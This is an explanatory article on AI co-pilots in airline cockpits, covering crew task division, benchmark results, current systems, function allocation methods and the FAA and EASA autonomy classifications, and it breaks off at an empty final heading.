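# AI Co-Pilots and Human Flight Crews: Dividing Tasks, Shifting Control, and Certifying the Design

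## What an AI co-pilot is and how a crew shares its work

An AI co-pilot is a system, usually with machine-learned parts, that performs flight crew tasks alongside at least one human pilot. Some of these systems only give advice, such as by searching the aircraft's manuals or comparing airports for a diversion, and leave any action to a pilot. Others can transmit on the radio, lower the landing gear or fly the aircraft from one runway to another while a pilot watches. All of them take on work that two pilots now divide under established procedures.

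### How two pilots divide a flight

At any moment in a two-pilot flight, one pilot, called the pilot flying, controls the aircraft's path. The other, the pilot monitoring, watches the flight path and the aircraft's systems, calls out deviations and steps in if necessary. These definitions come from *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), non-binding guidance for airlines from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Either the captain or the first officer can take either role, and they commonly swap from one flight to the next. The pilot monitoring used to be called the "pilot not flying". In *AC 120-71A* (2003), since cancelled, the FAA preferred the new name because accident data and studies of crews had shown how much depends on the monitor.

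The pilot flying keeps that role when the autopilot is on. The FAA wants this pilot to stay engaged with the flight path and to hand control to the other pilot before doing anything distracting. One pilot assigns control aloud, the other accepts it aloud, and the handover includes a short briefing on the aircraft's state.

When running a checklist, one pilot reads each item aloud and the other confirms it and responds, preferably with the actual setting. For "Autobrake", the responding pilot should state the switch position, because a reply of "set" makes a mistake harder to catch. Both pilots verify critical items such as flaps and landing gear before landing. When one pilot programs a navigation computer, the other independently checks the entries. The pilot flying commands any change in the aircraft's configuration, and whoever carries it out acknowledges the command. Only one pilot at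 a time should have their head down while the aircraft is moving.

If the aircraft drifts above the descent path on approach, the monitor calls out the error and expects the pilot flying to reply "correcting". If the pilot flying doesn't answer two calls, that pilot may be unwell without showing it. An airline's procedures can then require the monitor to say "I have control, going around", take over and break off the landing.

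Monitoring is also the part of the job people do least reliably. The FAA warns that the human brain has trouble with sustained vigilance, that continuous monitoring is hard when errors are rare, and that pilots often do not notice when their monitoring has slipped. Lapses occur in quiet periods as well as busy ones. An AI co-pilot that flies well nearly all the time would leave the human crew watching for rare errors.

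The captain holds both authority (the power to decide or act) and responsibility (being answerable for the result), even when monitoring while the first officer flies. Under the US rule quoted by AIN (2018), an aviation news outlet, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and is the "final authority" on its operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, this pilot may depart from any rule as far as the emergency requires. Under section 121.533 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), airline captains also have full control over the other crew members and their duties, including duties the captain isn't certified to perform. That provision dates from a period when many airliners carried a flight engineer or a navigator. Captains have long commanded specialists whose work they could not have done themselves, which is some precedent for commanding a machine.

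### What the cockpit already automates

Autopilots have flown aircraft since the 1910s. According to the National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), Sperry's autopilot of 1912 could hold an aircraft straight and level, and at a Paris show in 1914 it flew an aircraft past the crowd while both pilots stood on the wings. In 1947, a C-53 transport crossed the Atlantic on autopilot, including take-off and landing.

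On a modern airliner, three devices share the routine flying. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a heading or altitude, or to follow a route. Autothrust adjusts engine power to hold a speed. The flight management computer stores the route, works out when to climb and descend, and sends targets to the other two. Since the Airbus A320 of 1987, airliners have also had digital fly-by-wire controls, in which computers carry the pilot's inputs to the control surfaces. The computers can therefore provide envelope protection, limiting commands that would take the aircraft outside its safe range of speeds and attitudes. As a result, pilots spend less time handling the aircraft and more time managing and monitoring systems, according to *AI and Pilots… Can both go together?*, a Maltese government page from BAAI.

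All of this works within what Mykel Kochenderfer, who studies autonomous systems at Stanford, calls "a narrowly defined scope" (Muntean, *AI is learning to fly airplanes*, CNN, May 2026). The autopilot will descend to 6,000 feet once somebody has selected that altitude. A pilot still has to understand the controller's instruction, read it back, enter the number and check it. A pilot also has to work out why a warning light has come on, and where to land if a passenger falls ill.

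### What machine learning adds

Programmers write the logic of conventional software directly, and aviation authorities expect every function to trace back to a documented requirement. Engineers train a machine-learning model on large collections of data, and its behaviour follows from the statistical relationships found in training. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, explains that nobody can therefore trace the model's output back through program logic in the usual way. In 2014, the National Research Council similarly distinguished advanced automation, where experience rather than design "never" determines behaviour, from advanced autonomy, where it "usually" does. Its committee added that no single characteristic makes a system one or the other.

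In return, software can attempt tasks that were hard to handle with hand-written rules. Speech is the clearest example. Merlin, a Boston company, is developing a system that interprets a controller's spoken instructions, generates the reply and turns the assigned heading, altitude or airspeed into a command for the flight control computer. Other developers are working on diagnosis, where a system matches symptoms to the right page of the manual, and on decisions such as whether to divert.

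Learned behaviour can fail in conditions that its developers did not foresee, such as rare weather, unusual equipment failures and incomplete sensor data. This is why it is so important to know a system's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which testing has shown that it works as intended. For a function that flies approaches, the domain might specify certain kinds of runway guidance, a maximum crosswind and two working engines. The function may still work outside those limits, but testing has not shown that it does.

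*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 current language models could do the job of pilot monitoring on two simulated light aircraft, a Cessna 172S and a Piper PA-44-180. The models faced 73 emergency tasks, such as restarting an engine in flight. They could read instruments and operate switches, while the pilot flying kept continuous control of the aircraft. A run succeeded only if the model reached every goal in the aircraft's handbook procedure and broke no safety constraint. Correcting a switch later did not cancel a violation.

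Each model tried each task three times. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs, but it succeeded all three times on only 53.4% of the tasks. The leading models rarely took outright dangerous actions. In two thirds of all failed runs, the model achieved the critical outcomes but left another required step undone, often one it had completed in another run of the same task.

Yuan and colleagues gave the models no checklist text, which made the test harder than working in a real cockpit, where the checklist is always within reach. But the aircraft in their test are far simpler than an airliner. The models' inconsistency is the more important result for crew work, because a colleague who skips a different step each time is hard to monitor. This is a reason for an AI co-pilot to work from the approved checklist and never from memory.

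### Systems flying in late 2026

Present systems differ most in whether they can move the controls and in whether any authority has certified them.

| System | Can it move the controls? | Certified? |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford and US Air Force tablet assistant | No | No, a research tool |
| FOR-DEC AI | No, it supports decisions | No certificate reported |
| Garmin Autoland | Yes, in an emergency | Yes, first in 2020 |
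| DARWIN digital co-pilot | Yes, in emergency trials | No, a research project |
| Merlin Pilot | Yes, taxiing excepted in reports so far | No, under review |
| Joby's autonomous Caravan | Yes, from taxi to landing | No certificate reported |
| Reliable Robotics' Caravan | Yes, from taxi to landing | No, first approval expected in 18 to 24 months |

The tablet assistant comes from Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School. It runs on an iPad and uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model finds relevant passages in a set of documents and then answers from them. Beach (2026), in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*, reports that 24 pilots flew a Learjet 25 through two purpose-built scenarios, once with the assistant and once without, to measure workload, decision-making and the diagnosis of obscure failures. The team was still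 analysing the results in January 2026, so the claim that the assistant saves vital seconds is so far supported only by its developers' statements.

FOR-DEC AI, made by Kairós Aeroespacial, helps a crew organise information, compare options and identify what is uncertain. "The pilot remains the decision-maker," the company said at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) AI Days in September 2026, according to AVweb. The product was one of ten finalists from 50 submissions in a competition at the event. Attendees voted on the medals, and reaching the final does not give the product regulatory approval.

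Automatic emergency landing is much further along. Garmin's Autoland is aboard more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models, according to *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026). On the single-engine Pilatus PC-12 PRO, it starts when an occupant presses a button or when it detects that the pilot is inactive. It then selects an airport using weather, navigation data and the state of the aircraft, communicates with air traffic control, lands, stops and shuts down the engine. Both the FAA and EASA have certified that installation, according to AVweb's *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports one recorded activation outside testing. The two pilots aboard were not incapacitated, according to AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025). None of these accounts mentions a machine-learned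 component. Autoland is probably best classed as very capable conventional automation, and it is designed to take over when the crew can no longer work rather than to work alongside them.

The European DARWIN project has tried something closer to shared work. In May 2025, four test pilots made four flights in a light aircraft in Italy and acted out medical emergencies. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* reports that simulated drowsiness triggered alerts at several levels and a transfer of tasks to the machine, while simulated incapacitation triggered an emergency landing procedure. Four flights can show that such a sequence runs, but they provide little evidence of how often it would fail.

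Three American companies fly modified Cessna Caravans, single-engine utility aircraft, with a pilot aboard. On the Merlin flight that Muntean joined, software processed a mock air traffic controller's instructions and replied in a synthetic voice. The aircraft turned only after the test pilot said "Authorize". Later the software flew the approach through a slight crosswind to touchdown. New Zealand's aviation authority, working with the FAA, has since completed a review of whether Merlin tested its flight control and communication software against the stated requirements. Ryan (2026), in *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification*, makes clear that the review is a milestone short of final certification. Merlin says it has also agreed with the authority on what evidence the learned speech functions will require.

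Joby's Caravan crossed the United States in September 2026, covering 3,199 miles without a control input from its safety pilot, according to Ryan (2026) in *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast*. That distance is the total for all stages of a month-long tour. Case, in *'First' trans-USA autonomous flight*, writes that a pilot on the ground remained in charge, could change the flight plan and spoke to air traffic control, so people still did much of the crew's work. Reliable Robotics flew its own Caravan at Albuquerque in October, also under remote supervision. Its first product would keep a pilot in the cockpit, watching through a touchscreen, according to *Reliable Robotics hits a $1B valuation* (2026), published by the investment site Nexithon Technologies.

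Military aircraft have gone further in handing control to AI. In May 2024, US Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in an F-16 test aircraft under AI control during a mock dogfight, according to FLYING Magazine. That demonstration provides little evidence about using AI to fly passengers.

No machine-learned system with authority over an airliner's controls was publicly known to be certified by November 2026. The evidence is indirect because it comes from the trade press and developers, not from a regulator. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* reports that the industry has not handed flight-critical decisions to machine learning and uses it mainly for flight planning, maintenance and inspection. Developers' announcements are consistent with this, and a company that had won the first airline certificate would have strong reason to announce it.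 Merlin's current civil programme falls under the rules for small aeroplanes. For large civil cargo aircraft, Merlin (2026) reports only a non-binding memorandum with Israel Aerospace Industries. Its military project for the C-130J transport was still moving towards ground tests in November, according to Ryan (2026), in *Merlin Receives $8.9 Million for C-130J Autonomous Flight Program*.

### An example airliner

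A hypothetical twin-engine airliner has a captain, a first officer and an AI co-pilot. The AI can run checklists, tune radios, move the flaps and landing gear, and fly the two phases of flight it is approved for, cruise and approach. Its operational design domain for approaches requires both engines running, a working instrument landing system at the runway and a crosswind of no more than 15 knots. A data link connects the aircraft with the airline's dispatcher. The captain is in command, and the AI does nothing until a pilot gives it a task.

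During a descent, the first officer is flying and the captain is monitoring. The first officer calls for flaps. On today's aircraft, the captain would move the lever and announce the new setting, but here the AI does both. This frees the captain's hand but removes the action that used to draw attention to the flaps, so somebody must now check them deliberately.

The first officer then gives the approach to the AI. If the crew treats the AI as an autopilot, the first officer is still the pilot flying and must follow every movement. If the crew treats it as a colleague, both humans are monitors, and it is unclear which of them should take over. At 1,000 feet the crosswind rises to 18 knots, which is outside the domain. At a normal rate of descent, the aircraft is about a minute and a half from the runway.

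## Function allocation: deciding who does what

Function allocation is the assignment of each task in a flight to a human, a machine or both. Johnson treats it as a design decision in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck*, a report to NASA on work done between 2006 and 2010. Function allocation is often the only part of the relationship between crew and machine that designers can settle before anyone has drawn a display or written the machine's logic. Engineers have argued since 1951 about how to allocate functions well.

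### Fitts's list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the design of a future air navigation and traffic control system. It listed 11 abilities. People seemed better than the machines of the day at six: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from examples to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines seemed better at the other five: responding quickly and applying force precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once.

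Fitts's list later became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), his three main remedies for the weaknesses of human operators were training, design and automation. The paper criticizes the list's comparison of people with machines for encouraging engineers to make people perform more like machines.

Many engineers took a simple rule from the list, which is to give each task to whichever party does it better. The reasoning behind that rule has four premises and a conclusion:

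1. Designers can divide a flight into separate tasks and describe each one without saying who performs it.
2. For each task, they can find out whether a person or a machine performs better.
3. The answer stays true for long enough to build an aircraft around it.
4. Giving a task to a machine leaves the remaining tasks, and the people doing them, as they were.
5. Therefore the whole crew performs best when each task goes to the better performer.

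Flying is hard to divide into separate tasks because the tasks affect each other. If a pilot controls the aircraft's pitch while autothrust controls its speed, each affects what the other is controlling. Raising the nose, for example, slows the aircraft. Johnson cites this as a case of two parties with separate tasks ending up working against each other.

Comparing human and machine performance is also difficult. Fitts and his colleagues knew that someone would have to collect the data. Nearly 35 years later, as Jamieson and Skraaning recount, a critic named Price found that allocation methods still presumed such data would exist. Performance can also be measured in several ways. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, the best language model scored much higher on average performance than on consistency, so its rank against a human pilot could depend on which measure the designer values more.

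The 1951 report warned that its list could not account for what future machines would do, and several of the human advantages it listed have since shrunk. Software that searches an aircraft's manuals now recalls many of the relevant facts. Reasoning from examples to general rules is roughly what machine learning does. Fitts noted in 1962 that anyone who understood exactly how a person performs a task could, in principle, build a machine to do it. Machine learning loosens that requirement, since engineers can now train a model on examples of a skill that nobody has managed to describe.

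### The substitution objection

The most criticized premise of function allocation is that a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue that this is false because the real effects of automation are qualitative. It transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a count of who does what misses the main effect. They want designers to ask how to make people and machines "get along together."

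Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already described a similar problem in industrial plants. Automating a process can add to the difficulties with its human operator instead of removing them, particularly when designers leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator then has little to do in normal operation but must handle the hardest cases.

In cockpits, too, Johnson explains, when designers automate whatever they can, pilots pick up the tasks left over, which may have little to do with one another. Pilots also acquire duties that no one listed. They have to notice when the automation has reached its limits and retype a controller's instructions in a form the flight management computer accepts. Johnson cites a 1989 study by Wiener in which advanced automation increased pilots' workload.

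Defenders of the list reply that the 1951 report never presented it as a complete method. The report also mentioned cost, training, maintenance and the need to preserve people's skills. They add that advice to turn machines into good team players does not tell an engineer whether to automate the flap lever, and is hard to test because almost any outcome is compatible with it. Researchers can rarely measure the safety of a whole system directly, so they have to study its parts.

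Dekker and Woods make the stronger argument about substitution. If automating one task changes the others, giving each task to its best performer may not produce the best crew. But their question cannot replace the older one, because every aircraft design includes some division of work. The effect also varies by task. A machine that tunes the radio changes a captain's job very little, while one that flies the approach changes most of it. Engineers are still looking for a better method than the list. *Function Allocation* (2025), a paper for the nuclear industry, reports the first findings of a systematic review meant to identify techniques that suit current technology.

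### Requirements for a workable allocation

Amy Pritchett, So-Young Kim and Karen Feigh, who all contributed to the NASA report, continued the work in a series of journal papers. They still ask who does what, but they also consider the work that each allocation creates. They call the work of flying the aircraft "taskwork" and coordination within the team "teamwork". Moving a task to a machine reduces the pilot's taskwork but adds teamwork, such as entering instructions and checking results.

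According to *Requirements for effective function allocation*, each party must be able to perform every function it receives, and to perform them all together, including the teamwork involved. A captain can talk to a controller, check the flaps and monitor an approach, but perhaps not all in the same 20 seconds. Many such problems appear only in a detailed simulation or in real operations, especially where the parties' actions depend closely on each other. The paper also calls for designers to choose the allocation deliberately. An allocation that merely follows from what a supplier has managed to automate would not meet that requirement.

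### Eight measures of an allocation

To compare one allocation with another, Johnson draws eight measures from research on automation, human factors, teams and the structure of work.

- **Workload** is the number and duration of the actions an allocation demands of the pilot, including any periods when the demands exceed what the pilot can handle.
- **Coherency** is the extent to which each party has whole functions to itself. It falls when, for example, the pilot manages the altitude and the computer manages the route.
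- **Mismatch of authority and responsibility** is the number of functions that the machine performs while the pilot answers for the result. Each of these gives the pilot something to monitor.
- **Interruptive automation** is how often the machine breaks into the pilot's work, such as a checklist.
- **Boundary conditions** are the limits within which the automation works properly. The measure is how long it spends outside them or unable to meet its targets.
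- **Human adaptation** is whether the allocation still suits pilots when they change their way of working, for instance because they are rushed.
- **Stability of the work environment** is measured by the share of a pilot's actions that the pilot could not have predicted, either at all or in their timing.
- **Mission performance** covers results such as engine thrust used, time to land and altitude restrictions broken.

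The peer-reviewed paper *Measuring human-automation function allocation* presents its measures as usable in computer models, realistic simulations with human pilots, and real operations.

### The arrival and approach simulation

The NASA project tried out the measures on a simulated Boeing 747-400 flying into Los Angeles. Each run began at 31,000 feet, shortly before the descent, and ended at 150 feet on final approach. The pilot was a computer model, and no human subjects took part. The researchers compared four allocations:

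- In the **highly automated** one, air traffic control sent its instructions directly to the flight management computer, which managed the flight path. No airliner worked this way at the time.
- In the **mostly automated** one, the pilot received the instructions and programmed the computer.
- In the **mixed** one, the computer followed the route while the pilot set targets for altitude and speed.
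- In the **mostly manual** one, the pilot set targets for heading, altitude and speed. The autopilot still moved the controls.

Four scenarios tested these allocations: a normal arrival, a late clearance to descend, an unexpected change of route and an unexpected tailwind. Each scenario except the normal arrival had three versions. The model pilot worked in one of three ways: reacting only to immediate needs, scanning the instruments by routine, or looking ahead. It could handle at most three, seven or 50 actions at once, with 50 being in effect no limit. All combinations come to 360 runs, 90 for each allocation.

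| Measure | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot actions per flight | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |
| Functions belonging wholly to one party | 67% | 71% | 67% | 76% |
| Functions the machine performs and the pilot answers for | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Interruptions to checklists and briefings per flight | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Seconds well off the commanded speed | 146 | 147 | 161 | 157 |
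| Seconds needing a faster descent than the limit allowed | 172 | 177 | 109 | 74 |

The action counts and the two rows in seconds come from the runs without an effective workload limit. The mixed allocation was the most demanding for the pilot, who had to set targets as in the mostly manual design and also monitor the computer's route. In the two more automated designs, the pilot mostly monitored. Johnson's conclusion that automation changed the nature of the workload without reducing its total is too strong, because the highly automated design needed about 30% fewer actions than the mostly manual one. That difference was not statistically significant, but it may still be real.

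The two designs with more automation interrupted the pilot about a fifth as often. This contradicts the common complaint that automation interrupts people, but the reason is specific to the model. The automation held speed more closely, so it set off fewer overspeed warnings.

No allocation performed best in every scenario. When the clearance to descend came late, the aircraft was more than 400 feet off the planned descent path for 621 and 650 seconds under the two more automated allocations, compared with 435 seconds under each of the others. It also broke more altitude restrictions under those two, because the computer had a programmed limit on its rate of descent. In the tailwind scenario, the more automated allocations did better because the computer corrected the path continuously, while the pilot did so only at intervals. Neither thrust nor time to land differed noticeably between allocations.

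Some of these results follow from the researchers' modeling choices. They assumed the pilot would not notice the programmed limit on the descent rate, which put the automated designs at a disadvantage when the clearance was late. The last row of the table also compares different limits: the computer's setting for the more automated designs and the aircraft's physical maximum for the other two.

The count of mismatches also depends on the researchers' assumption that the autopilot is responsible for its basic control of heading, airspeed and vertical speed. Under the FAA guidance on crew duties, the pilot flying keeps that role when the autopilot is on. If pilots are responsible for those three functions too, every count in the table rises by three and the order stays the same.

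When the simulated pilot could handle only three actions at once, it dropped monitoring before other work. This result was nearly inevitable because the researchers had generally given monitoring a lower priority, but the FAA's warnings about lapses in monitoring make that assumption plausible. If real pilots also give monitoring a lower priority, an allocation that relies on them to monitor will lose that monitoring during the busiest minutes of a flight.

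### Interdependence analysis

The eight measures help a designer judge an existing allocation, while interdependence analysis helps construct one. The analysis is part of coactive design, a method for human-robot teams that Matthew Johnson (not the Johnson of the NASA report) and colleagues published in 2014.

The designers first identify the capacities each task requires, such as sensing, knowledge, judgement and physical action. To do this, they need to divide the task into fairly small steps. One way is to split it into acquiring information, assessing it, planning a solution and acting, as Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues do for any function in *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, a paper about remotely piloted aircraft. Choosing a diversion airport, for example, becomes gathering weather and runway data, judging which airports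 are usable, picking one and telling the controller. Different members of the crew may be suited to different steps.

For each piece, the designers choose one team member as the performer and grade that member according to whether they can do it reliably alone, can do it alone with some risk of failure, can contribute but need help, or cannot do it. They grade every other member as a supporter, according to whether that member's help could make the work more efficient, could make it more reliable, is essential, or is not available. Then they repeat the grading with a different performer. The result is a chart of possible arrangements, including ones in which a second party could step in if the first has trouble, whereas Fitts's list leads to a single owner for each task.

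Wherever two parties depend on each other, the designers specify what each must be able to observe, predict and direct. Suppose the AI runs the checklist for a failed engine. One item cuts off that engine's fuel, and doing this to the wrong engine would leave the aircraft without power, so the captain's help is essential there. The captain must be able to observe which item the AI has reached and which engine it has identified, predict that it will stop before touching the fuel switch, and direct it to pause or go back. The AI must be able to detect when the captain has confirmed the engine or has turned away to answer a controller.

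Designers can turn these requirements into display and software specifications, which gives them a practical way to address Dekker and Woods's question about getting along. But the grades are still the designers' judgements. Without data on how reliably a pilot or an AI performs each piece of the task, interdependence analysis has the same weakness that Price found in the methods of the 1980s.

### A diversion, allocated in two ways

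Suppose the AI is flying the example airliner in cruise when one engine fails. The aircraft cannot hold its altitude on the remaining engine, so it must descend to a lower altitude, fly to another airport and land. Suppose also that the AI's operational design domain for cruise includes level flight on one engine, but its domain for approaches requires both engines. The AI may therefore not fly this approach.

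Work can be allocated by capability, with the AI doing every task it is approved to do, or by role. Under allocation by role, the first officer flies throughout, using the ordinary autopilot, while the captain handles communication and configuration and the AI runs the checklists.

| Task | By capability | By role |
|---|---|---|
| Descend to a lower level | First officer | First officer |
| Run the engine failure checklist | AI | AI |
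| Choose an airport with the dispatcher | Captain | Captain |
| Talk to air traffic control | Captain | Captain |
| Tune the radios | AI | Captain |
| Fly level towards the airport | AI | First officer |
| Descend, approach and land | First officer | First officer |
| Move the flaps and landing gear | AI | Captain |
| Run the approach and landing checklists | AI | AI |
| **Handovers of flying between AI and pilot** | **3** | **1** |
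| **Monitoring duties created by the AI** | **5** | **2** |

Both allocations begin with the first officer taking over from the AI when the engine fails. Allocating by capability adds two handovers, one to the AI after the aircraft levels off and one back before the final descent. The monitoring count uses the NASA report's rule that a duty to monitor arises when one party performs a task and another is responsible for the result. The pilots are responsible for the whole flight, so each task the AI performs creates one such duty. The count excludes one pilot's ordinary monitoring of the other, which occurs in both allocations.

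Allocating by role gives the captain two more tasks to do by hand, tuning the radios and moving the flaps and gear. Each takes a few seconds. The captain also handles all communication with air traffic control, whereas under the other allocation the captain talks on a radio that the AI tunes. The first officer has to manage the flight path for longer, but avoids taking over an aircraft flying on one engine just as the workload is rising.

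For a short diversion, allocating by role looks better. Over an ocean, the level part of the flight might last two hours, and the first officer could use some of that time to prepare for a difficult landing. Letting the AI fly the level part alone, with everything else still divided by role, would bring the totals to three handovers and three monitoring duties. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how tiring it is to monitor the AI for two hours. The count doesn't measure this, because checking the flap setting and watching the flight path for two hours each count as one duty.

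Under both allocations the AI has no part in flying the approach. In an interdependence analysis, the designers would ask whether the AI could still support the first officer, perhaps by calling out deviations in speed and height, if testing had covered that use. They would also identify what the captain needs to observe. A crew used to giving approaches to the AI should learn as soon as the engine fails that it is no longer available to fly them, while the captain is still choosing an airport and can favour one with a long runway and little wind.

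## Levels of autonomy, and the dispute over tool or teammate

Assigning tasks to the AI during the diversion doesn't determine how much freedom it has in performing them. An AI that runs the engine failure checklist could read each item aloud and wait, move a switch once the captain approves, or work through the whole list and report at the end. A level of autonomy describes how far a machine can go in deciding and acting before a person has to approve, help or step in.

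A system's autonomy is different from its skill. A thermostat works all day without supervision. Software that recommends a diversion airport may be far more sophisticated, but it has almost no autonomy if the captain chooses the airport and flies the aircraft there.

### From ten steps to four functions

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, in a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. Its ten steps, as listed in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, are roughly these:

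1. The person makes every decision and takes every action without help.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
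9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts alone, and ignores the person.

The Merlin test flight was an example of step 5, because the aircraft turned only after the test pilot said "Authorize". The EUROCONTROL paper describes an assistant for airport tower controllers that works at step 6. The assistant proposes a new order for landings and take-offs, which takes effect after a short time if the controller does nothing.

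The scale combines the machine's authority to act with how much it reports to the person. The machine gains authority from step 4 to step 7. From step 7 to step 9, it already acts alone, and only the amount it reports changes. The scale also concentrates on deciding and acting, although gathering and interpreting information is a large part of what an AI co-pilot could do for a crew.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed setting a separate level of automation for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing among alternatives, and carrying out the choice. A system can have a high level for one function and a low level for another. EASA summarises their model in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024).

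COMBI, a prototype in the EUROCONTROL paper, helps an airline crew find a new destination when bad weather rules out the planned one. It suggests up to three airports based on fuel, distance, runway length and passengers' connections. COMBI therefore does most of the analysis, reaches about step 3 in deciding, and takes no action. An ordinary autopilot does nearly the reverse, flying to an altitude that somebody else has selected. Rating either system with a single number would hide this difference.

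### The European levels

EASA built its own classification on the four-function model. Issue 02 has three levels, each with two parts.

| Level | EASA's name | Who decides and acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | The human, with better information |
| 1B | Cognitive assistance | The human, with help in choosing a decision or action |
| 2A | Cooperation | The AI acts under human direction, and the human can check every decision and intervene in every action |
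| 2B | Collaboration | The AI makes some decisions with relative independence, and the human can intervene in every action |
| 3A | Advanced automation, safeguarded | The AI, but after an alert the human can override selected decisions and actions |
| 3B | Advanced automation, non-supervised | The AI, with no human involved |

EASA defines authority here as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. At Level 2, the human gives up some authority but can override the machine at any time and remains accountable. At Level 3, the machine has full authority, and EASA expects that this will require rethinking accountability.

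At Level 2A, cooperation, the AI helps a person achieve that person's goal, and designers fix in advance which tasks it performs and when. At Level 2B, collaboration, the human and the AI pursue a shared goal, share an understanding of the situation and can change the division of tasks in real time. EASA calls the division of tasks at a given moment the "allocation pattern". The "allocation scheme" is the full set of tasks that the AI could receive, and it stays fixed at both levels. For example, an AI with no access to the landing gear can't gain it through negotiation.

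EASA's example of collaboration is a descent in which the AI manages the speed and the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude and trim. The example is weak because a pilot who flies by hand with autothrust on already divides the work this way, and because Johnson cited this kind of split as a cause of conflict. EASA also wants every task to be "discrete and complete", but speed and attitude affect each other.

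### The American categories

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) assigns one of four categories to each task, or set of tasks, that a machine performs, rather than a level to the whole system.

| Category | Can the automation perform the task? | Must a pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot perform the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps the pilot | Yes | Yes |
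| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, though perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes, in all possible conditions | No | No |

The category helps to determine how reliable the automation must be and what qualifications the pilot needs. With supervised automation, a pilot can notice a fault and take over. Autonomous automation has no such backup, so it must respond properly to every possible condition. By this definition, the Joby Caravan does not fly autonomously while a safety pilot aboard can take the controls, although news reports call it autonomous.

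The FAA also separates control tasks, such as holding a speed, from information tasks, such as calculating fuel, and expects their approval criteria to differ. An AI co-pilot would usually perform both kinds.

### What Issue 03 changes

EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June 2026, and the changes to the levels are mostly additions. Issue 02 had named Level 3 without giving guidance on it. In its announcement of Issue 03, EASA (2026) describes Level 3 as covering operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

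There is also a new Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with a user and without any link to decision-making, according to *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a conference in September. EASA attributes this level to its AI Roadmap, a planning document. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Issue 03, reports that the new issue includes Level 0 and keeps levels 1A to 3B. A blog is a weak source for a regulator's text, but this one is consistent with EASA's own descriptions.

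The blog also describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate technical system does the monitoring in place of a person.

EASA's use of "teaming" has narrowed as well. Issue 02 used it for all of Level 2, and so did EASA's November 2025 announcement of a rule proposal, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The June 2026 announcement calls Level 2 "cooperation and collaboration" instead. If the blog's account is right, "teaming" now refers only to 2B.

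### Three functions of the example airliner

The table classifies three functions of the example airliner's AI using the regulators' definitions. Flying an approach appears twice because its classification depends on what the pilots are doing.

| Function | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Run the engine failure checklist, with the captain confirming the fuel switch | 2A | Assistive for reading items aloud, supervised for moving switches |
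| Move the flaps on a pilot's order | 2A | Supervised |
| Fly an approach while a pilot watches throughout | 2A | Supervised |
| Fly an approach while both pilots do other work unless alerted | 3A | Alternative |

The two schemes treat the flaps the same way but the checklist differently, because EASA asks applicants to describe tasks at the highest level at which the human and the system interact, while the FAA may require them to break a large task into smaller ones. The FAA's approach is more informative here because it can separate reading a checklist item from moving a switch. If the AI misreads an item, the captain may catch the error before it has any effect, but if the AI moves the wrong switch, the captain has to undo it.

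The FAA and EASA differ most on how to classify an approach that no pilot monitors. The FAA calls this alternative automation, a category that assumes a pilot can still fly the approach when conditions require it. EASA's closest level is 3A, where the machine has full authority and accountability is unsettled. EASA also describes the Level 3 user as remote or absent, which doesn't fit two pilots in the cockpit.

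Suppose the crosswind then rises to 18 knots, beyond the AI's limit of 15. A pilot who is watching might notice, but if nobody is watching, the AI must detect the change itself and alert the pilots early enough for one of them to take over. Designers who want to reduce the crew's workload by not requiring a pilot to watch would therefore have to show that the alert is reliable.

The FAA's categories have a gap too. Suppose the AI could notice that the captain was busy and offer to take over the radio. Under EASA's definitions, this ability would move the system from 2A towards 2B, because the division of tasks could change in flight. The FAA would classify the radio work and the flying separately, and neither category would show that the AI had initiated the handover.

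### The case against a single scale

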